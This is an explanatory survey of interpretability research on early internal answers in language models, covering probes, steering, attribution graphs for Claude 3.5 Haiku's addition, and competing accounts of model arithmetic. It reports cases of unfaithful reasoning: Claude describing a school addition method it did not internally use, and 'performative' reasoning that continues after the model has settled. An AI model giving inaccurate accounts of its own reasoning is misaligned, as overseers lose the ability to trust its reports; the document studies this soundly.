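# Internal priors and shortcut answers in language models

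## How a model can hold an answer it has not written

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many now write out a page or more of working before they answer a question. Researchers have often found information about the answer in the numbers inside these models before any of the working appears. A person asked for 17 × 24 may think "about 400" before working out 408. What would it mean for a language model to do the same, and would the rough figure change what the model writes next?

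The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, used this product to contrast the fast thinking that lets people reject 123 and 12,609 at a glance with the slow, effortful steps that lead to 408. His example is only an analogy for language models, because how people multiply isn't evidence about what a network computes.

### What happens between question and answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, word fragments, digits or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input through all its layers to a prediction of the next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer and token position during a forward pass.

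A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the activations at the equals sign in "17 × 24 =" can take in both factors. A feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the effect of a layer as a sum:

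activations after the layer = activations before it + attention output + MLP output

In this scheme, the network does not have to finish one calculation before it starts another. Different components can add the product's approximate size and its last digit to the same activations.

Each pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. How much of the answer one pass must determine depends on how the model divides text into tokens. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors in small models, points out that Llama 3 has one token for any whole number up to three digits, so it writes "408" in one pass, while the Qwen models write 4, 0 and 8 in separate passes.

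A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, gets around this limit because the model writes intermediate results, such as "17 × 20 = 340", that later passes read as input. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long reasoning before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well.

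A language model carries only the text so far and its activations from one forward pass to the next, but those activations can hold an answer it has not written. In the usual design, each position draws only on earlier positions, so the activations over the question stay the same however much reasoning follows, and any later token can attend to them. If the activations at the last token of the question encode something like "about 400", that information is still available five hundred tokens later, though the model may not use it.

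### Two meanings of "before"

A claim that a model has an answer "before" it reasons can be about layers or about text.

Within one forward pass, a model does some computations one after another and others in parallel. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say that a model takes such steps "in its head". They found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it computes a rough total and the last digit in parallel. The model answered immediately without writing any reasoning, so this example doesn't show a rough total forming before written reasoning.

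In terms of position in the text, "before" means that the answer is present when the question has ended and the written reasoning has not begun. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call an answer already determined at this point a pre-committed answer. They look for it at the colon that ends the prompt "Let's think step by step:". Finding it there does not show how the model got it. While processing the question, the model may have worked through every step the problem needs, retrieved a memorised fact, or responded to a superficial cue in the wording.

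Evidence that a model computes in parallel within a pass is therefore not evidence that it has an answer before it writes its reasoning, or vice versa. A rough total in the middle layers may help predict the next token without affecting a long solution. A link is still plausible. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite the addition pathways to support their view that reasoning models form an early guess that then disturbs the reasoning. To establish the link, researchers would have to find the rough pathway in a model that goes on to reason, interfere with that pathway, and see the reasoning change.

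### Four claims

The idea that early answers quietly bias a model's reasoning contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. An early answer exists inside the model.
2. Researchers can read it out.
3. It affects the later reasoning, the final answer, or both.
4. The written reasoning does not disclose it.

A model could hold an answer in a form that no current tool can decode. A powerful enough decoder can also produce an answer the model doesn't hold, by computing it from other information in the model. For example, a person given the numbers 17 and 24 can multiply them and report 408, even though 408 was not stored anywhere.

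Reading an answer out of a model's activations also does not show that the answer affects anything, because activations can contain what Barez and colleagues describe as leftover information, which no later computation uses. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths from the prompt to the final answer, one through the written reasoning and a direct one that bypasses it. An early answer that does have an effect could act along either path. It might bias the reasoning towards itself, in which case the reasoning does produce the final answer, or it might determine the final answer whatever the reasoning contains. It might also lengthen the reasoning without changing the answer, which is the effect that Dang and colleagues mainly study.

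Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. A worked solution to 17 × 24 that never mentions an early estimate of "about 400" is therefore unfaithful only if the estimate affected the answer. A case for hidden bias needs evidence that an early answer affected the final one and that the written reasoning omitted it, both in the same piece of reasoning.

### Tools that use the model's own outputs

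The simplest tool is the direct answer, which is what a model outputs when the experimenter makes it answer with no written reasoning. To get one from a reasoning model, Dang and colleagues insert a sentence in which the model declines to think further, then the marker that closes its reasoning, then the word "Answer:". They collect 64 direct answers per question, using varied wordings, because the model may favour several answers rather than one. For 17 × 24, the sample might include 408 forty times, along with some 398s and 418s.

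Direct answers support the claim that researchers can read out an early answer. They are weaker evidence that such an answer exists when the model is free to reason, because demanding an instant reply may produce a guess that would not otherwise have formed. Dang and colleagues checked for this and report that direct answers agree with what the model's activations contain. A direct answer may also come from unwritten reasoning rather than a hunch. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it answered at once, and 51% when meaningless filler text separated the problem from the answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the same kind of test on 43 benchmarks to measure how much reasoning models can do without writing it down.

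Forced answering means asking a model for its answer before it has finished reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this after each sentence of the reasoning. One of their questions involves a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. If the model picks 7.2% after the first sentence and again at the end, the later sentences have not changed its answer. The complete reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% on algebra word problems.

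This again measures readout, since it shows when an answer becomes available. An early answer that matches the final one did not necessarily cause it. Someone who knows 12 × 12 by heart can still multiply it out without relying on memory and get 144 both ways. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning may be faithful even if it is written after the conclusion is settled, and that reasoning may be unfaithful even when it changes the answer.

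### Tools that read or change activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the final answer, from a model's activations. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose that at some position there are only two, (3, 4). If the probe measures only the direction (1, 0), its score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. A high score might mean "yes" and a low one "no".

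A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Guessing gets 50% right with two equally common answers and 25% with four. If 80% of the answers in the data are "yes", a probe that always outputs "yes" is right 80% of the time. Many studies therefore report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. If two "yes" cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two "no" cases score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Cox and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on whether a sentence about sport was plausible. A probe on the activations just before the reasoning predicted the eventual answer with an AUC of 0.956.

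A probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave words random labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. One simple probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy but also scored 71.2% on the random labels, so only the 26-point gap was evidence of information in the model. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), cites Hewitt and Liang's finding that more complex, non-linear probes tend to show smaller gaps. A probe's failure is also inconclusive. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that ordinary probes on single tokens did little better than chance during long reasoning, while probes that pooled activations across many tokens recovered the model's final answer. With good controls, then, a probe supports readout and makes existence likely, but it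 cannot show an effect.

For that, someone has to intervene. Ablation removes a piece of information and checks whether behaviour changes. In the two-number example, deleting everything along the probe's direction turns (3, 4) into (0, 4); for activations h and a direction w the general rule is

h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

Steering instead adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations, giving h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. If v is (1, 0) and α is −6, the same activations become (−3, 4), and a model that uses this direction should move from "yes" towards "no".

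A model can hold a word before writing it, and that word can shape the text leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose opening line ends in "grab it". The model ended the next line with "rabbit", and the researchers found activity representing that word at the line break, before the model began the line. When they suppressed it, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. The team found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

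Ablation and steering can both mislead. If ablation changes nothing, another route may have supplied the same information. If it does change something, the deletion may have removed unrelated information too. Steering can change answers just by damaging the model. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a model reduced to guessing will reverse about half its answers, so Cox and colleagues compare each push with an equally large one in a random direction at right angles to it. Steering may also require an unnaturally strong push. In another of their experiments, Lindsey and colleagues had to apply a pattern at about four times its natural level before the output switched. Steering therefore shows that a direction can affect the answer, but not how much it does so when nobody interferes.

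None of these tools shows whether the model disclosed its early answer, so a person or another model has to read the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash partial reasoning and asked which option, if any, the text had settled on. Where probes or forced answering found the final answer well before Gemini could, they called the reasoning performative, meaning that it continued as if undecided after the model had become confident. This comparison is evidence about disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the early answer influenced anything.

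### First guesses and their neighbours

A first guess is the answer, or spread of answers, that a model favours based on the question alone. Dang and colleagues call it "internal bias". That name suggests error, but a first guess can be right.

A heuristic is a simple internal rule that favours some answers but rarely determines a single one. For example, 17 × 24 must end in 8 because 7 × 4 = 28. An approximate pathway, meaning internal computation that narrows an answer to a rough range, might place the product between 350 and 450. Together they still leave ten candidates. Mistakes can reflect this kind of partial information. In the easier products that *Close enough?* examined, when the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 94% of the time, against a baseline of about 45%. Google's Gemma did not show this pattern.

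A shortcut skips a step that the problem logically requires. For example, finding the capital of the state containing Dallas requires identifying the state as Texas, but a direct association from Dallas to Austin happens to give the right city without that step. Unlike a heuristic, a shortcut can produce a complete answer.

A statistical prior over answers is a tendency to give some answers whatever the question, typically because they were common in the training text. It is easy to mistake for a first guess about the problem. A model that outputs "400" for 17 × 24 may have estimated the product, or it may just tend to output round numbers. Changing the question to 17 × 42 helps to distinguish these explanations. The product is now 714, so a model that is estimating should output something around 700, while a model with a fixed tendency to answer 400 would still output 400.

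## The approximate and exact pathways behind two-digit addition

Two-digit addition gives a close view of an approximate pathway. In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight model at the time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method and used 36 + 59 as a worked example. In the other paper, Lindsey and colleagues examined what the same addition machinery does in other settings. When tested on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, Haiku got them all right.

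### How the researchers traced the computation

An MLP block consists of many small units called neurons. A natural way to study the block is to find out what makes each neuron active, but a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks with units that are easier to interpret. They call these units features. A feature reads the activations at one layer and stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. If it becomes active, it contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. For any given layer:

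imitated MLP output = sum, over features in this layer and earlier ones, of (feature's activity × feature's output vector for this layer)

The transcoder was trained to match the MLP outputs closely while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the features gives a replacement model, which matches the original imperfectly. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply the exact difference between the replacement and the original. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The error nodes guarantee that this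 corrected version gives the original's output, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach that output in the same way.

An attribution graph is a map of the corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Each arrow has a strength:

arrow strength = activity of the source feature × weight connecting it to the target

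A feature becomes active if the contributions from its incoming arrows add up to more than its threshold. For example, if a source with activity 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3, and another source contributes −1, the target receives 2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the less influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then manually group features with similar roles.

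Addition suits this method because researchers can test every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b between 0 and 99, and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. They plotted the results as an operand plot, a 100 × 100 grid with one number along each side. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers produces vertical or horizontal stripes. A feature that responds to the sum produces diagonal stripes, because 36 + 59, 37 + 58 and 38 + 57 all lie on the same diagonal. A feature that responds only to a combination of properties, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, produces a regular pattern of dots.

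A fixed tendency to output 95 would look the same across the whole grid, so these patterns are evidence that the features depend on the numbers in the question. The plots also showed the team some of its mistakes. Working only from examples of ordinary text, the team had thought a feature represented "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 plus 9".

### From 36 + 59 to 95

Most of the computation takes place at the equals sign, and the graph has two main branches:

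| Stage | Approximate pathway | Ones-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "near 30", "near 59" | "ends in 6", "ends in 9" |
| What to add | "add something near 57" | "add something ending in 9" |
| Combination | "near 36 plus near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Sum | "sum is near 92" | "sum ends in 5" |

The two branches meet at a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and Haiku outputs 95.

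The labels on the approximate side don't add up exactly, since 36 + 60 is 96, not 92. Each label stands for a fuzzy range, and the researchers chose the labels by hand. The table also simplifies the graph. Ameisen and colleagues' fuller diagram divides the approximate side into low-precision and moderate-precision paths and includes a second combination feature for "near 40 plus near 50".

Haiku runs both pathways in the same forward pass, at the same token, so it does not first answer 92 and then correct it to 95. The approximate pathway favours all outputs near 92, and the exact pathway favours all outputs ending in 5, but neither pathway alone determines the answer.

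Ameisen and colleagues found the same split when they examined the connections between features across all 10,000 sums. Low-precision features directly promoted outputs in their range, while the "6 plus 9" feature directly promoted outputs ending in 5. Almost no feature represented the full solution until the very last layers. As far as the transcoder can detect, then, Haiku has only partial information about the answer for most of the pass.

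### Why a rough range is enough

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the approximate pathway limits the sum to between 90 and 99, a last digit of 5 identifies the sum as 95. The range can shift somewhat without changing the answer, because every ten-number range from 86–95 to 95–104 contains 95 and no other number ending in 5.

If the range moves one step too far, the answer is wrong by ten: 85–94 gives 85, and 96–105 gives 105. A mistake in the approximate pathway alone should therefore produce a sum that has the correct last digit but is too high or too low by a multiple of ten. A mistake in the ones-digit pathway alone should produce something like 93, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. If the range is too wide, it can contain more than one candidate, as 80–99 contains both 85 and 95.

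The approximate pathway needs no carrying because it works with the size of each whole number, so its total already includes the extra ten. In school addition, the 9 in 95 comes from 3 + 5 plus a 1 carried over from 6 + 9. The approximate pathway does need more than the tens digits, though. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which still leaves both 85 and 95 as possible answers, so features as specific as "near 36" and "near 60" are useful.

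Ameisen and colleagues found that real features cover fuzzy ranges, with widths from 2 to 50, unlike these sharp-edged ones. The pathways combine by adding support for particular outputs. Suppose the approximate pathway gives 2 points to each number in the low-to-mid nineties and the ones-digit pathway gives 3 points to each number ending in 5. Then 92 gets 2 points, 85 gets 3 and 95 gets 5. The correct answer, 95, wins because it is the only number both pathways support.

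### Why the model needs a lookup step

It might seem simpler for the model to have a feature that detects "the sum ends in 5" directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues show that a single feature can't do this, using a smaller case. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. But the input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions, one from each number. If u(a) is the contribution of the first number and v(b) that of the second, the total input is f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), and therefore

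f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose the feature is active whenever its input is above zero, and the two correct pairs, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, give it inputs of 3 and 2. These inputs total 5, so the inputs from the two incorrect pairs, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, must also total 5. At least one of those inputs must be above zero, so the feature will wrongly respond to at least one incorrect pair. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It applies to last digits too, because a feature that responds to both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 must also respond to 6 + 8 or 7 + 9.

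The solution is an intermediate lookup feature that responds to one combination of properties, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. If each of those endings contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the feature activates only when both are present. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" takes input from the "6 plus 9" feature, the "7 plus 8" feature and others like them. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, much as many people do. The approximate pathway has the same structure, with "near 36 plus near 60" as its lookup step.

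The algebra proves only that some intermediate step is necessary. The evidence that Haiku uses this one comes from the graph and experiments on the model.

### What happened when researchers interfered with the pathways

An attribution graph describes the corrected replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions in Haiku itself. They set the features in one group at a time to the negative of their original values and measured the effect on later features and on the output. This is a stronger intervention than setting the features to zero, which Ameisen and colleagues often found too weak to change the output. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of the underlying mechanism.

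When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6", the features along the whole ones-digit pathway weakened, while "sum is near 92" stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently output 98. One explanation fits this result but not the result of suppressing "ends in 9". It holds that without the 6, the model behaves as if it were adding 9 to 9, which makes 18, so the answer ends in 8. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then leave 6 plus 6, which makes 12, and produce 92, but Haiku output 91. The researchers warn readers to be skeptical of such "numerology".

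Both experiments are still consistent with the more modest conclusion that separate features determine the answer's size and its last digit, since the answer stayed in the nineties while its last digit changed. The answer of 98 also suggests that "near 92" shouldn't be taken too literally, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88. Other features must have helped keep the answer in the nineties, and Ameisen and colleagues credit the remaining magnitude signals.

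By contrast, suppressing the low-precision input features ("near 30" and "near 59") weakened the low-precision lookup features and the estimate of the sum but didn't affect the ones-digit pathway. Either pathway can therefore fail without disrupting the other.

When the researchers suppressed the "6 plus 9" lookup features, which come further along, Haiku's probabilities spread over about five numbers. Suppressing the final "ends in 95" feature spread them more widely, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this wider band may come from the "near 92" features. If so, it shows the rough estimate acting without the exact digit.

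The researchers hold attention fixed during the experiments, so the direct connection between two features is a fixed weight, and a feature's immediate target almost has to respond as the graph predicts. Effects further downstream are a stronger test of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the strongest evidence, which makes the 98 and the 91 more informative than a drop in activity one step downstream.

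### How much the graph leaves out

Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it can trace the information that reaches the equals sign but cannot explain why attention moved it there. On some questions, this omits the most important part. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Attention probably matters less for short sums, and the researchers chose examples in which it wasn't central. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can explore attribution graphs, now also supports a later method from OpenMOSS that adds interpretable attention units. That method works on Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than Haiku.

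The transcoder also misses some of what the MLP blocks do. For the largest version trained on Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, which is roughly the share of the MLP outputs that the features fail to reproduce. This average across layers doesn't measure how much of the account of addition is wrong, because the missing part could be irrelevant to 36 + 59 or could contain another pathway. Even where the features reproduce an output well, they may compute it differently from the original model. When the team made the same change to the 18-layer model and to its replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

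The number of prompts is also small. The connections across all 10,000 sums suggest that the layout is general, but the published interventions on "calc:" prompts concern 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as existence proofs. Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), and a reasoning model can write thousands of words.

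Later work bears on whether transcoder features are real parts of a model or products of the training method. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features closely matched a single neuron, and in late layers these accounted for over half of all feature activity in most of the models. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next and matched the MLP's computation poorly. Those transcoders differ from the one Anthropic trained on Haiku, but the result is a reason to check the Haiku findings with a method that doesn't depend on a transcoder.

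*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 10,000 addition problems through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and identified one neuron that tracks the last digit of the sum and another that tracks the tens digit. This supports the idea that a model handles the last digit and the approximate size of a sum separately, although a tens digit is more specific than an approximate range. The 18-layer research model had families of features similar to Haiku's but less precise. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this may be why it got 98.6% of the sums right instead of all of them.

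Researchers outside Anthropic can now look for such pathways in open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for these models and lets users change feature values to see the effect on the output.

### The same features in other contexts

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where it was active, and often found an implicit sum. One was in a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. A new period began at minute 6, and the model predicted it would end at minute 45.

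Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Here the last digit changed exactly as the arithmetic predicts, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The experiment also shows that the lookup feature can affect the output when nobody has asked for a sum. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition is still unknown.

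This reuse makes it plausible that the same features are active when a model does small sums partway through a long written solution, although the *Polymer* example only involves predicting the next token.

### Claude's account of its own addition

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the answer to 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it got 95. Claude said it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The researchers computed the attribution graph for the "95" in this conversation and found the same set of input, lookup and sum features as before, so the change of prompt does not explain the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its computation.

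The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to do sums differently from how it learned to explain them. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably use the school method. Its internal method emerged as training adjusted the network to make better predictions, so the model had no written description of that method to imitate.

Claude wrote its explanation after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have produced the 95. Claude had also written no reasoning before the answer that an early estimate could have biased, so this is not a case of written reasoning hiding such an estimate. The exchange shows that a model's description of its own computation can be wrong, even when the answer is right and the description is a valid way to reach it.

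If Claude had written out the school method before answering, the written steps might have determined the answer. Each small sum, such as 6 + 9, would still have come from features like the ones in the graph. The description would then have been accurate about the overall method but left out how the model did each step. Lindsey and colleagues' cosine examples, in which Claude wrote its reasoning before the answer, are more direct evidence about biased reasoning.

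### When an intermediate result competes with the answer

In 36 + 59, the two pathways support the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues found pathways that led to different outputs when Haiku correctly completed the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. By default, the features for "4 plus 5" pushed the model towards outputting 9, an effect the researchers call an "impulse". The same features also fed later features that use 9 as a step towards 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favoured this second route because the multiplication still had to be done.

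This is the closest that the addition studies come to a premature answer. For part of the forward pass, the network supports a complete, specific and wrong output, 9. But 9 is the exact value of the part in brackets, which is needed to reach 27, rather than a rough guess at the whole expression. The push towards 9 and the route to 27 also operate within a single pass, so the model doesn't output 9 and then correct it.

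The evidence for this account is the attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues say it suggests a general strategy in which the model reuses the same lookup features for many calculations, and the context determines whether their result is the answer or a step towards it. If that is right, the model could output 9, an intermediate result, when the contextual cues are too weak to override the push towards it. When the model writes out a solution that starts with "4 + 5 =", the same push favours the correct next token.

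## Competing accounts of how models do arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the rough size of 36 + 59 separately from its last digit, but that finding comes from one model and one method. Researchers who have studied arithmetic in open models with other tools disagree. Some describe a collection of memorised rules of thumb, others a single procedure that treats numbers as positions on circles, and others separate machinery for each decimal digit. Early answers would look different depending on which account is right. A model that estimates size well should first guess close to the right value, whereas a model that works digit by digit might favour an answer that is wrong by exactly 100.

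### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether models learn a general method for arithmetic or memorise the answers, and concluded that models do neither. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts with single-token answers, such as "226 − 68 =".

They first looked for the parts of each model that matter, using activation patching. The model processes "226 − 68 =" and, separately, an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =". The researchers then rerun the first prompt with one component's activations copied from the second, and measure how far the output moves from 158 towards 38:

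effect = ½ × [(rise in probability of 38 ÷ its old probability) + (fall in probability of 158 ÷ its new probability)]

For example, if the swap raises 38 from 1% to 3% and cuts 158 from 80% to 40%, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

In Llama 3 8B, most MLP layers mattered for arithmetic, but very few attention heads did. Each attention layer has several heads, which work independently. Six heads were enough for addition, while multiplication needed 20. Three of the heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation of every component outside this circuit of heads and MLPs with that component's average, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

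Patching neurons one at a time showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, did most of the work. To find out what each one does, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of numbers. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the conversion of activations into a score for each token, to numbers from earlier in the network. This reveals which answers a neuron promotes. They sorted the neurons into five types of heuristic:

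- Range: a number in the question, or the result, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180.
- Remainder: a number leaves a certain remainder on division, as even numbers leave 0 when divided by 2.
- Digit pattern: a number has certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
- Identical numbers: both numbers are the same, which in subtraction promotes 0.
- Multiple results: in division only, a neuron promotes a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

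An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. The test is fairly loose, since it requires only a 60% overlap between the prompts a rule covers and the same number of prompts on which the neuron is most active. A neuron labelled "even result" may therefore miss many even results.

No single neuron determines the answer, but the neurons' effects add up. The table works through 226 − 68 with four rules, each worth one point. Llama 3 8B has a neuron for the first rule. The other three rules are made-up examples of the remainder type.

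| Rule about the result | 158 | 163 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Without the last rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. Real neurons add different amounts. Some respond to only one of the numbers, for example to 226 being even, and these mostly supply information to later neurons instead of promoting an answer directly.

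Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. When they removed all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy fell less on prompts it doesn't cover. In a second test, they removed neurons whose rules applied to each prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer cut accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

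The account also has to explain wrong answers. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on prompts the model got wrong than on those it got right, even though the failed prompts had more matching neurons on average. The errors therefore do not seem to come from too few rules applying.

These experiments show that the neurons matter and that their labels help predict where they matter. But the rules could still be parts of a well-organised procedure, which would also need neurons that respond to ranges and remainders.

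### Waves across the number line

Zhou, Fu and colleagues had described such an organisation a few months earlier in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then examined how strongly each layer promoted every possible answer.

Fourier analysis breaks any such pattern of scores into waves. A wave's period is the distance between its peaks, so a wave of period 2 can peak at every even number and one of period 10 at every number ending in 8. A wave of period 520 rises and falls only once over the whole range of answers. For 15 + 93 = 108, a simplified version of the model's scores is

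score(n) = cos(2π(n − 108)/2) + cos(2π(n − 108)/5) + cos(2π(n − 108)/10) + cos(2π(n − 108)/520)

All four waves peak at 108, which scores 4. Its neighbour 109 scores only 1.12, but 118 scores 3.99 because the three short waves repeat every ten numbers and only the long wave differs between 108 and 118. The real model weights its waves unequally, but its long, low-frequency waves still favour numbers of about the right size, and its short, high-frequency waves identify the exact one.

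Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the long or the short waves from different parts of the model. The accuracies were:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

MLPs therefore do most of the estimating, and attention contributes more to the exact part. But the MLPs must also carry some of the exact information, because removing their short waves did little harm by itself and much more harm once attention had lost its short waves too.

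The model's mistakes are consistent with this account. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model often got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

This model also comes closer than Haiku to guessing first and correcting later. When the researchers applied the logit lens to layers 20 to 30, the favoured answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers refined it. This happens within one forward pass, and the model was trained specifically on addition.

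The waves came from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. A GPT-2-XL that learned addition from scratch had no such short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it number representations from a model trained on text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) later found that models trained on addition from scratch do develop circular representations if answers span several tokens, because producing each token then requires computing a remainder. With single-token answers, several strategies work, and the outcome varies with the training method.

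### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned the waves into a proposed procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right and the other two about 80%. In each model, the activations for a number a roughly fit the formula

activations(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

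The nine values in the brackets are the number itself and a pair of coordinates on each of four circles. C is a table of weights that converts these nine values into the model's thousands of activations. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and here four circles share one line.

Addition then works like moving the hands of a clock. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 and 59 are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees and add up to 342, the position of 95. A slightly inaccurate reading of this circle gives "about 95", and the circles with smaller T can correct it. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

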